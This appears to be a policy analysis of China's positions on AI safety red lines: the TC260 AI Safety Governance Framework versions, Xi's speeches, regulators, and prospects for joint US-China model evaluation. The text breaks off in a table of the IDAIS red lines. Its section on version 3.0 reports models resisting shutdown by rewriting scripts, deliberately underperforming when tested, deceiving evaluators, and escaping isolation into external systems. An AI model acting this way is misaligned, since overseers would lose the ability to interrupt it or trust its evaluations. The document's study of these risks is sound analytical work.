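# China's positions on AI safety red lines and the prospects for joint international evaluation

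## Red lines, evaluations and who speaks for China

Chinese leaders, ministries, standards bodies, laboratories and scholars have all named things that artificial intelligence must never do or be allowed to do. Their statements range from speeches by Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the state, to lists of questions that a company must put to its chatbot before release. These statements matter outside China because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run, test or alter the model. A dangerous flaw in one of them would affect other countries, as would a flaw in an American model. This is why there is interest in joint evaluation, in which institutions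 from several countries share test methods, data, models or results. Its prospects depend partly on how precisely each side states its limits and partly on whether the Chinese body that states a limit can enforce it.

### From slogan to threshold

A red line is a behaviour, use or capability of AI that someone declares unacceptable whatever its benefits. Most public red lines are looser than this. A typical example is *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a commentary on global AI governance from the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. It calls on governments to draw safety red lines that nobody may cross and to keep AI under human control at all times. It names no specific line, so a developer could agree with all of it without changing anything.

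A slogan of this kind, such as "AI must stay under human control", needs two more steps before a laboratory can check it. The first is to prohibit a specific behaviour that would violate it. For example, an AI system must not copy itself to another computer unless its operator has told it to. Developers then know what is off limits, but not whether a given model would do it. The second step is to set a threshold, a measurable test result at which the line counts as reached. Testers might put the model on a sealed network, give it the means to copy itself and a reason to do so (such as a notice that the operator will soon shut it down), and run the scenario 100 times. They might treat the line as crossed if even one run ends with a working copy on a second machine.

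The numbers in this example are invented, but real evaluations would face the same difficulties. A model that copies itself in 3% of runs has roughly a 5% chance (0.97^100) of completing 100 independent runs without doing so. The parties to an agreement would have to decide how many runs are enough, and whether they are concerned with what a model does unprompted or what it can do when instructed. One workable answer is to treat the ability to self-copy as a yellow line, an early-warning level that calls for stronger safeguards, and to reserve the red line for copying without being prompted. Testing for copying would not show whether a model might escape control in other ways, such as by deceiving its operators.

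A companion piece in Qiushi, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), concedes much of this. It says that countries differ on where to draw ethical red lines for autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, and that a shared wish to govern AI does not automatically produce compatible rules.

### What a tester needs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The tester first needs access to the model. A tester can download an open-weight model, and can also retrain it to see whether its safeguards can be removed. With a closed model, the tester depends on the developer, who may offer only an account for sending questions and reading answers.

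China's internet regulator released a standard in March 2025 that sets requirements for test data, and it took effect that November. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions to check safeguards against 31 listed risks. The bank must cover every language the service supports, and the developer must update it at least once a month. Other Chinese evaluations are more like British or American ones. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions tests of whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals.

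Finally, an evaluation needs a grading rule, which a person or a model judge (an AI model that marks the answers) applies. The rule can matter more than the questions. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with official initiatives. A grader looking for helpful answers would fail the first two models, but a grader using a set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard would pass them, because that set lists Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity". One question to three models is thin evidence of how Chinese models behave in general, but it shows that two institutions could ask the same model the same question and report opposite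 results.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese term for what such tests measure is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. English speakers in the field tend to use "safety" for harm from the system itself and "security" for protection against hostile people. In official Chinese usage, *anquan* also includes the security of the Party's rule. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that this range of meanings makes the boundaries between frontier risk, public safety and regime security harder to see than in American policy debate.

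In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, listed six AI risks. The first was threats to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (as translated in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), which included cheap, machine-made political rumours. He also cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in automated hacking. An American official could discuss hacking with Chen at length, but political rumours would be harder to discuss because the official might consider some of them news.

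"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) has a similar history. For years senior leaders called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought the context suggested they had national security and sovereign control in mind, not the technical safety of the systems. This may be changing. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points to his mention of "loss of control" (失控), a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. It is his first known mention of that risk specifically in AI. She is not sure, though, that he means the same thing by it as safety researchers abroad do.

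Analysts disagree about how far the two vocabularies have converged. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated as "AI safety and security" in its English version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it strongly resembled international thinking about catastrophic risk. Alex Colville, writing for China Media Project, doubts this because ten of the seventeen also had input into the March 2025 standard, whose list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". The overlap shows that the signatories knew their regulator's first priority, but not that they had no other risks in mind, and a standard for what chatbots may say was always likely to open with politics. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, also finds that over about two years the regulator has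 added cyberattacks, psychological harm and extreme risks to its older concern with content. The safest way to interpret a Chinese document on AI *anquan* is to check which risks it lists and which of those anyone tests.

### Whose statement binds whom

Lee sorts China's institutions by priority. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, prioritise control. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology prioritise speed; they are charged with getting AI agents and similar products into more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A smaller community worries about frontier risk and has far less institutional power. Sheehan, who favours talks with Beijing, describes much the same division of labour, with more weight on the CAC's recent interest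 in extreme risks. His agreement is useful because some readers will distrust Lee's picture, in which the regime's security outweighs everything else, given that Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that exists to strengthen the United States in technological competition. Both are outside observers, and Sheehan calls parts of his account informed speculation.

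Xi is clearly the highest authority on China's AI policy. One of the four points in his July speech, as summarized in Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), was to heighten awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. This statement sets no threshold and is not a law that a company could break, but officials have to act on it. Qiushi calls Xi's remarks a fundamental guide to follow and a guide to action. Chen's essay, translated into English by David Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, covers eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI before it discusses any risk. Officials must therefore produce plans and rules that fit Xi's words, but a wide range of rules might fit. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Arcesati leaves open whether the result will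 be more safety research or just tighter control of the industry.

In mid-November 2026 the Party's journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November, so the wording was probably deliberate. The warning is not binding, however, and some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. An article in *Qiushi* also carries less weight than a speech by Xi, though it is hard to say how much less.

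Party commissions and the State Council, China's cabinet, give direction and approval, but the ministries, the NDRC and the CAC issue almost all of the binding regulations on AI, Sheehan finds. Not every ministry can bind companies on AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs runs AI diplomacy through its arms control department, and its statements to other governments represent China's position abroad but do not bind developers at home. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership and now has only an indirect role in regulation. The industry ministry co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of State Security takes part in testing for cyber weaknesses, but Chen's essay is an argument and has no legal force. After ChatGPT's debut, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government, but never announced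 this.

The CAC is the most important body for a company with a model to release. It has written binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it runs the registration and testing that a model must go through before launch. Observers disagree about its place in the hierarchy. China Media Project puts it directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, while Sheehan describes it as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Sheehan's account is more specific, and it would put the CAC close to the top leadership.

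TC260, the committee that drafts technical standards, works under the CAC. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on research by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng describes Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. In practice, the upper layers can make the lower ones binding, because a developer that wants its chatbot on the market must file it with the CAC and pass the CAC's standards, whatever their formal status. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is a catalogue of risks that the drafters of later standards work from, and no such requirement enforces it.

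State-backed laboratories and associations know the models better but have less authority. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own yellow and red lines, which bind no other developer. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (state-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI), is a coalition of existing organisations that speaks for China abroad and advises the government. Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship to the state. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai laboratory, also leads the new working group on AI safety and security standards, Sheehan notes in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, so the laboratory's thresholds could still be adopted in a standard.

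Companies' safety commitments bind only the companies that make them, and only loosely. Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, an international set of company promises on frontier safety. DeepSeek reportedly tests for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results, according to Lee. Sheehan thinks Chinese laboratories do far less of this testing than American ones because complying with government rules already takes so much of their effort.

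Foreigners hear most from Chinese scholars and retired officials, who cannot commit the government to anything. In the months before the May 2026 summit, the newsletter AI Safety in China recorded calls for engagement from Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Only Xie was speaking for the government. The others are still worth listening to, because leaders in China often take policy ideas from academics. Outsiders can learn less from their agreement with official policy. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the quiet of that debate to control rather than consent. If she is right, the absence of Chinese critics of a policy is not evidence that experts support it.

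### Three kinds of talks

The people who understand testing therefore seldom have the authority to order it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on the bureaucratic obstacles to AI talks between the US and Chinese governments, calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington too. Diplomats have long had different dialogue formats for experts and for decision-makers.

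The State Department's *Formal diplomacy* defines Track 1 as government-to-government diplomacy through formal channels. The AI dialogue that the White House announced after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 is a Track 1 format. Only Track 1 participants can commit their governments, so only Track 1 could set up an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack.

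In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials take part in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Officials can try out ideas and report the reactions home without having promised anything. China and the United States held the third round of one such dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026, and its topics included cooperation on AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

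The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes Track 2 dialogues as limited to non-governmental experts. Concordia AI counts twelve such dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. One of them, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University on AI and national security, had lasted seven years when Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* appeared. Track 2 dialogues can produce written agreements, but they cannot give a foreign tester access to a company's model. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), for example, followed four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing and was signed by former officials, academics and business people.

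They can work on the vocabulary, though. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a glossary of AI terms in national security that one privately funded Track 2 dialogue published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It prints the American and Chinese definitions of each term in parallel, with no attempt to agree on a single one, so that each side can look up what the other means.

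## What the Chinese government says about AI risk and control

Chinese diplomats spoke of AI escaping human control well before Xi Jinping did. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that governments had to keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He called for testing throughout a system's life, and for people to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by officials and scholars from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The collection is a good guide to what officials have said, but because MIRI chose statements that suggest China would cooperate, it is a poor guide to how much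 weight officials give those statements.

### From the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 Action Plan

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi put forward in October 2023, is the founding text of China's current position, and later documents are presented as ways of carrying it out. A 2024 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, summarizes the Initiative's main demand on risk as continuing to improve the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The Initiative sets no minimum level for any of these qualities. Its text, issued by the Foreign Ministry, also encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks and supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern the technology.

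The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The full text, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing AI as an international public good that brings unprecedented opportunities for development and unprecedented risks. In it, Beijing renewed its call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and argued that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He also wanted governments to agree on a global framework as soon as possible.

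Some of the leadership's language in this period was more vivid. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition among countries would end in a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In June 2026, Li told the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. That remark comes from OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a machine-written summary, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

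In nearly all of these statements, the Chinese government proposes an international framework as the remedy for AI risk. This may well be the right remedy, but it would also give China a say over rules that American companies and agencies would otherwise write without Chinese input. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards.

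### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the keynote address, "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", at the World AI Conference. According to DW, he had never attended before. Li had represented the leadership there in 2024 and 2025.

The call for "secure and controllable" AI was the second of four points in Xi's speech. The Gansu provincial government's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* lists it after openness and innovation-driven development, and before exchange between civilisations and global governance. Xi also spoke at length about fairness between countries. He said that AI should be a symphony of cooperation, not one country's solo performance, and warned of "new historical injustices" if developing countries went without it.

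The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that he asked the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic risks (faults in the technology) and derivative risks (its wider effects on society). He said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He described a control system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, meant to ensure that AI "is always under human control".

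Xi set no threshold, and he did not specify which humans should be in control. A user, a developer and a government can all claim to control the same system, and their wishes may conflict. If officials build the measures Xi listed, however, they will eventually need thresholds, because an early-warning system cannot work until someone decides what counts as a warning sign, and an emergency plan needs a definition of an emergency.

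### The first two versions of the Framework

The most detailed statement of the official position is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the CAC's standards committee. The committee has published a new version each September, during national cybersecurity week.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, with its own English text. The framework says nobody can rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, this was China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited the document with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", but the framework gave developers few measures for addressing them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases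 Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration that set out goals and principles and left the detail for later.

Version 2.0 of the Framework, dated 15 September 2025, was closer to an instruction manual in Geopolitechs' view. It listed more than thirty measures by stage of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, companies that deploy one should check third-party tools for weaknesses, and those that operate one should keep logs. The technical measures also included kill switches for halting a system.

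Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework also changed the loss-of-control scenario. In the new scenario, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. This matters for testing because a leap, unlike a gradual rise in ability, might happen between two tests, before evaluators have time to notice it. Version 2.0 made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a separate principle of governance. In a commentary on the CAC's website, an expert explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose".

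*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies two other additions in version 2.0. The drafters acknowledged that people could misuse open-source models, an awkward admission given how many of them Chinese companies publish. The only countermeasure they proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread from such models, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The drafters also wrote that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly, whereas version 1.0 had a brief and ambiguous remark about changing industries.

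Accounts differ on how much of this was new. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says version 1.0 dealt with faults in AI and its applications, and version 2.0 added wider effects such as those on employment and ethics. Geopolitechs finds that version 1.0 already covered all three groups of risk, including job losses and AI that develops self-awareness. Wen's account fits the emphasis of the two versions better than their content, since version 1.0 also included loss of control, the most extreme of the wider effects.

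### Principles and risk classes in version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It wrote the document under the CAC's guidance, with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, other research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The document is about 130 pages long, with the Chinese text followed by the English. It consists of principles, a classification of risks, technical and administrative responses, guidelines for those who build, deploy, run and use AI, and three appendices.

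TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sets out five principles, the first of which is tolerance. Regulators should leave room for mistakes in new technology, for instance through sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. They should still act promptly against risks to the public's rights and interests, to national security, and to "human survival and development". They should also grade risks and match their response to the grade, under the principle of risk-oriented and agile governance. The next principle divides responsibility among developers, service providers and users, and combines technical measures with management. Another calls for international cooperation, including through the world AI organisation that China has proposed.

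The fifth principle has the same title as in version 2.0, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, but its text is newer. It repeats Xi's list of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, including the closing phrase about keeping AI under human control, two months after he used it. The preface also repeats his call to heighten risk awareness and ensure that AI is safe and controllable. The drafters added one point of their own, naming AI agents that behave uncontrollably as a prominent risk. Agents are systems that use software tools to plan and carry out tasks, rather than only answering questions.

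The classification has three parts. Inherent risks come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when it fails in use, and they include risks from agents and robots, as well as cyberattacks. Secondary risks, which the English text also calls derivative, are effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

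Most of the evidence on loss of control is in the first of these classes, under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations. The drafters write that a model may break rules to complete a task, gain system privileges and outside resources without permission, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. They then summarise cases from industry reports without naming the models. Some models refused when users told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so they could carry on. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. In another case, a model trying to raise its test score exploited a flaw in its environment, broke out of isolation and broke into real external systems. This may be the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a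 platform for sharing models.

These passages are the most useful in the document for anyone who hopes to test models jointly with Chinese institutions, because they describe behaviour that a laboratory could try to reproduce and have nothing to do with politics. Like evaluators elsewhere, the drafters conclude that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to interrupt a system and the validity of safety tests, since a model can pass a test for dangerous abilities by performing badly on purpose.

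Other entries would be harder to agree on. The document lists supply-chain risk among the inherent risks of AI and attributes it to "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. That phrase refers to the United States, or at least includes it. The document also repeatedly mentions illegal content as a possible result of poor training data or of attacks on a model's safeguards. It is more even-handed about open and closed models than one might expect. It says that outsiders can't easily audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, while users can remove those of open models and no developer can repair every copy.

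### Grading, agents and self-improvement

Appendix 1 gives TC260's principles for grading a risk, using dimensions that include the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it. A model that a national hospital network used to decide which patients to treat first would get a higher risk grade for both setting and scale than the same model answering visitors' questions in one museum.

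This approach suits product regulation but is less suited to frontier risks, because a model could be dangerous before anyone outside the laboratory has used it. An unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills would have no public users and perhaps no defined application, so only its level of intelligence would count against it. A grader could weight intelligence heavily enough to compensate, but foreign testers who work with capability thresholds would want to know how the weighting was done.

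Officials have presented matching measures to grades as one of the main advances in version 3.0. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes an assessment system in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. He wants the tests to change as the technology does. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needed regular, professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

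The agent rules are in Appendix 2, a risk management framework that is the longest of the three appendices, at nine pages in the Chinese text. The main text divides agent risks into four groups: excessive permissions or stolen credentials; misunderstanding the user's intention or drifting from the goal while planning; compromised tools and services that the agent calls on; and compromised memory, which an attacker can fill with false information or read for secrets.

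As groundwork, TC260 had published a separate 90-page report on agent safety. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report covers eleven threats and gives countermeasures for each. Most are everyday operational problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Concordia AI read the proposals to limit agents' autonomy and provide ways to intervene in a running system as a sign of some concern about loss of human control.

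The CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. "Operational loss of control" is listed as a security risk. The guidelines partly answer who should be in control, at least for agents, and a tester could check compliance by overruling an agent mid-task and recording whether it obeyed. The guidelines are also meant to spread the technology. In Sinocism's translation, the opening passage places them under the State Council's plan to bring AI into the whole economy and gives their purpose as the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents.

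The preface to version 3.0 says that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which can then make further improvements faster. The English version says that whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can anticipate and control "demands attention and vigilance". TC260 presented the sudden leap in version 2.0 as something that might happen one day, but in version 3.0 it treats the acceleration as under way and only the outcome as uncertain.

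Attention and vigilance are mild demands, though. The principles don't include a way to measure how much AI contributes to its own development, or a rate of improvement at which a laboratory should slow down. The introduction calls for active research into shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that the drafters think such limits still need to be worked out.

### What the Framework obliges anyone to do

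The Framework is guidance, not law. Wen agreed that it was not mandatory when China Central Television's interviewer raised the point in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme broadcast just after the release. He called it a yardstick that regulators could use to assess companies, and said companies that followed it would earn their users' trust. Geopolitechs, writing about version 2.0, described the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI without issuing new binding rules.

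The Framework's principles and its account of model risks contain no numerical threshold at which a developer should stop training a model or withdraw it from use. The Framework is voluntary, so even the grades in its appendices cannot create a legal duty to halt. The strongest instruction in the principles is to take timely measures against grave risks, and regulators would have to decide what measures and how soon.

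The interviewer said that version 3.0 drew "red lines" by specifying prohibited acts in the downloading and use of open-source models. These would be limits on what people may do with a model, not on what a model may be able to do. Wen did not repeat the phrase. He answered that safety requirements should rise and fall with the level of risk, which is close to the opposite of a red line. The phrase is also missing from the English extracts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), where Wen only notes a call for stronger management of open-source safety.

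The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides which chatbots reach the market, so it could still add the passages on shutdown and deception to the tests that companies must pass. Until it does, developers do not have to act on them.

### Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown

In the introduction to its principles, TC260 calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. It also repeats the standard formula that development and safety deserve equal weight. These aims are hard to satisfy all at once, and a proposal to slow AI down would force officials to choose among them.

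Such proposals came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay on the promise and grave dangers of AI that also described a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. He called for slower development, and others in the American industry issued their own warnings. On 14 September, the day of the Framework's release, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance.

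Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026) shows that the ministry headed this statement as a response to claims that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. Lim presents it more broadly as a rebuke to Amodei's essay, which could suggest that China had dismissed the idea of slowing down. When reporters asked Guo about the warnings from American researchers the next day, he was conciliatory. He said he had noted the remarks, and that it was all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

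In a television interview, Wen's interviewer asked him about an American executive who wanted companies to train models more slowly and who also considered China's progress a danger to the United States. Wen called this argument one-sided, and he too spent his answer on the claim about China. *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, attacked the slowdown itself and called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The official replies, however, neither accept nor rule out a slower pace. They object to a proposal that would slow everyone down while treating China as the threat.

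That objection has some merit, since a pause that left American companies ahead would benefit them, and Amodei had framed the matter as a contest. But the objection also let Beijing avoid saying what it would do if the self-acceleration described in TC260's preface continued. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports a related complaint among Chinese experts, who ask why the United States claims to lead the discussion of AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework for regulating AI.

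### Chen Yixin's list

Chen Yixin's essay appeared in the government magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信) on 13 September, a day before the Framework. Its list of six risks, which begins with political security and hacking, is the clearest statement of what the security apparatus fears from AI.

Chen's third risk is espionage and leaks. He writes that foreign agencies use AI to collect Chinese data and that careless Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products. He adds that attackers could take remote control of users' devices through "lobster", an open-source agent tool that became hugely popular in the first half of 2026. His fourth risk is that countries that lead in AI use entity lists, technology controls and closed-source products to hold others back. The fifth is disruption to the way China governs society, through opaque algorithms, poisoned data and decisions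 for which nobody is clearly responsible. The sixth is the transformation of war, and his example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of Chen's six headings is loss of control. He comes closest in discussing automated cyberattacks, in which AI fights AI, but the danger he describes is a hostile state or organisation with a powerful tool. His first heading is also about people, namely enemies who spread rumours in a country where, by his figures, more than 500 million people use AI products. Cowhig thinks the underlying worry is that persuasive, human-sounding text is so cheap to produce that it could threaten the leadership of the Communist Party.

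The list is better evidence of the ministry's priorities than of the whole government's, because a minister of state security would be expected to write about enemies. The ministry has also addressed AI that misbehaves without an enemy behind it. On 17 September it released details of a case in which AI had "hijacked" a website and secretly set up an "underground forum", according to China News Service's *AI"劫持"网站并偷建"地下论坛" 国安部披露细节* (2026).

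Chen's fourth risk and TC260's entry on supply chains both concern American export controls, which the security ministry and the standards committee treat as an AI *anquan* problem. A Chinese delegation that brought either document to a discussion of AI safety could therefore raise chip restrictions and consider them on topic, though American negotiators would probably see this as a diversion.

### Catastrophe or political control

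Some observers think this is the main purpose of Beijing's talk of AI safety. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a contributor summarises the critics' view that China has a long history of dissembling in military talks and arms control, and would use engagement as cover for complaints about export controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, considers China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety "low". Lee and Colville have supported a different sceptical reading, in which Beijing's concern is sincere but is about the regime's security.

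Neither reading fits the texts very well. A government that cared only about political content would have no reason to describe models that tamper with shutdown scripts or underperform on purpose. The regulator's interest in such dangers also goes beyond one document. In early September, China News Service's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) covered a CAC warning about five kinds of AI risk, and later that month an issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* carried a headline about the regulator's concern with loss of control and biological risks. The idea of a performance for foreigners better explains the English translation and the release about ten days before Xi's visit to Washington. But TC260 had published the two earlier versions in the same week of September in 2024 and 2025, and all three versions include the loss-of-control scenario.

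The concern about catastrophe therefore looks genuine, at least among the technical officials who write these documents. Thorbecke (2026) is sceptical of much apocalyptic talk about AI, but *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* also treats the warning about self-acceleration as an acknowledgement of risk. Thorbecke wants China and the United States to slow the race and open direct channels between their companies and researchers. A November warning in *Qiushi* about threats to human survival followed the Framework, and *Qiushi* has far more political authority than a standards committee.

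Several accounts suggest that Chinese policy circles recognize the risk of AI escaping human control but give other issues higher priority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Geopolitechs observed that discussion in Chinese policy and industry circles was still mostly about chips, model filing, content rules and copyright. Some of these accounts predate the incidents of summer 2026, so priorities may have changed since.

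Political control and fear of catastrophe also overlap more than the debate suggests. A party that depends on controlling information, infrastructure and the armed forces has reason to fear a system that nobody can control. That motive would be enough for it to join tests of whether a model resists shutdown or escapes from a sandbox, but would also make it much less willing to let foreigners test its models' output on politics or to publish weaknesses that it considers state secrets.

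The government's requirements for companies are the best evidence of its priorities. The compulsory tests for chatbots begin with core socialist values, while developers have only non-binding advice from TC260 on resistance to shutdown and deception of evaluators. This may change. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times.

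## Red lines proposed by scientists and the thresholds that test them

In March 2024, six months before TC260 published the first version of its Framework, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University had started the previous October with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The red lines have no legal force, and the signatories set no numerical thresholds for them, but they named particular abilities and acts that a laboratory can begin to design tests for. Shanghai AI Laboratory has since built a framework around similar limits and tested eighteen models against it.

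### The Beijing statement

The table below paraphrases the lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The right-hand column is an interpretation of what a tester would have to establish.

| Red line | What the signatories ruled out | What a tester would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or to create new systems of similar or greater ability | Whether the model can do it |
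| Power seeking | Actions that unduly increase the system's power and influence | What the model does unprompted, and how much is undue |
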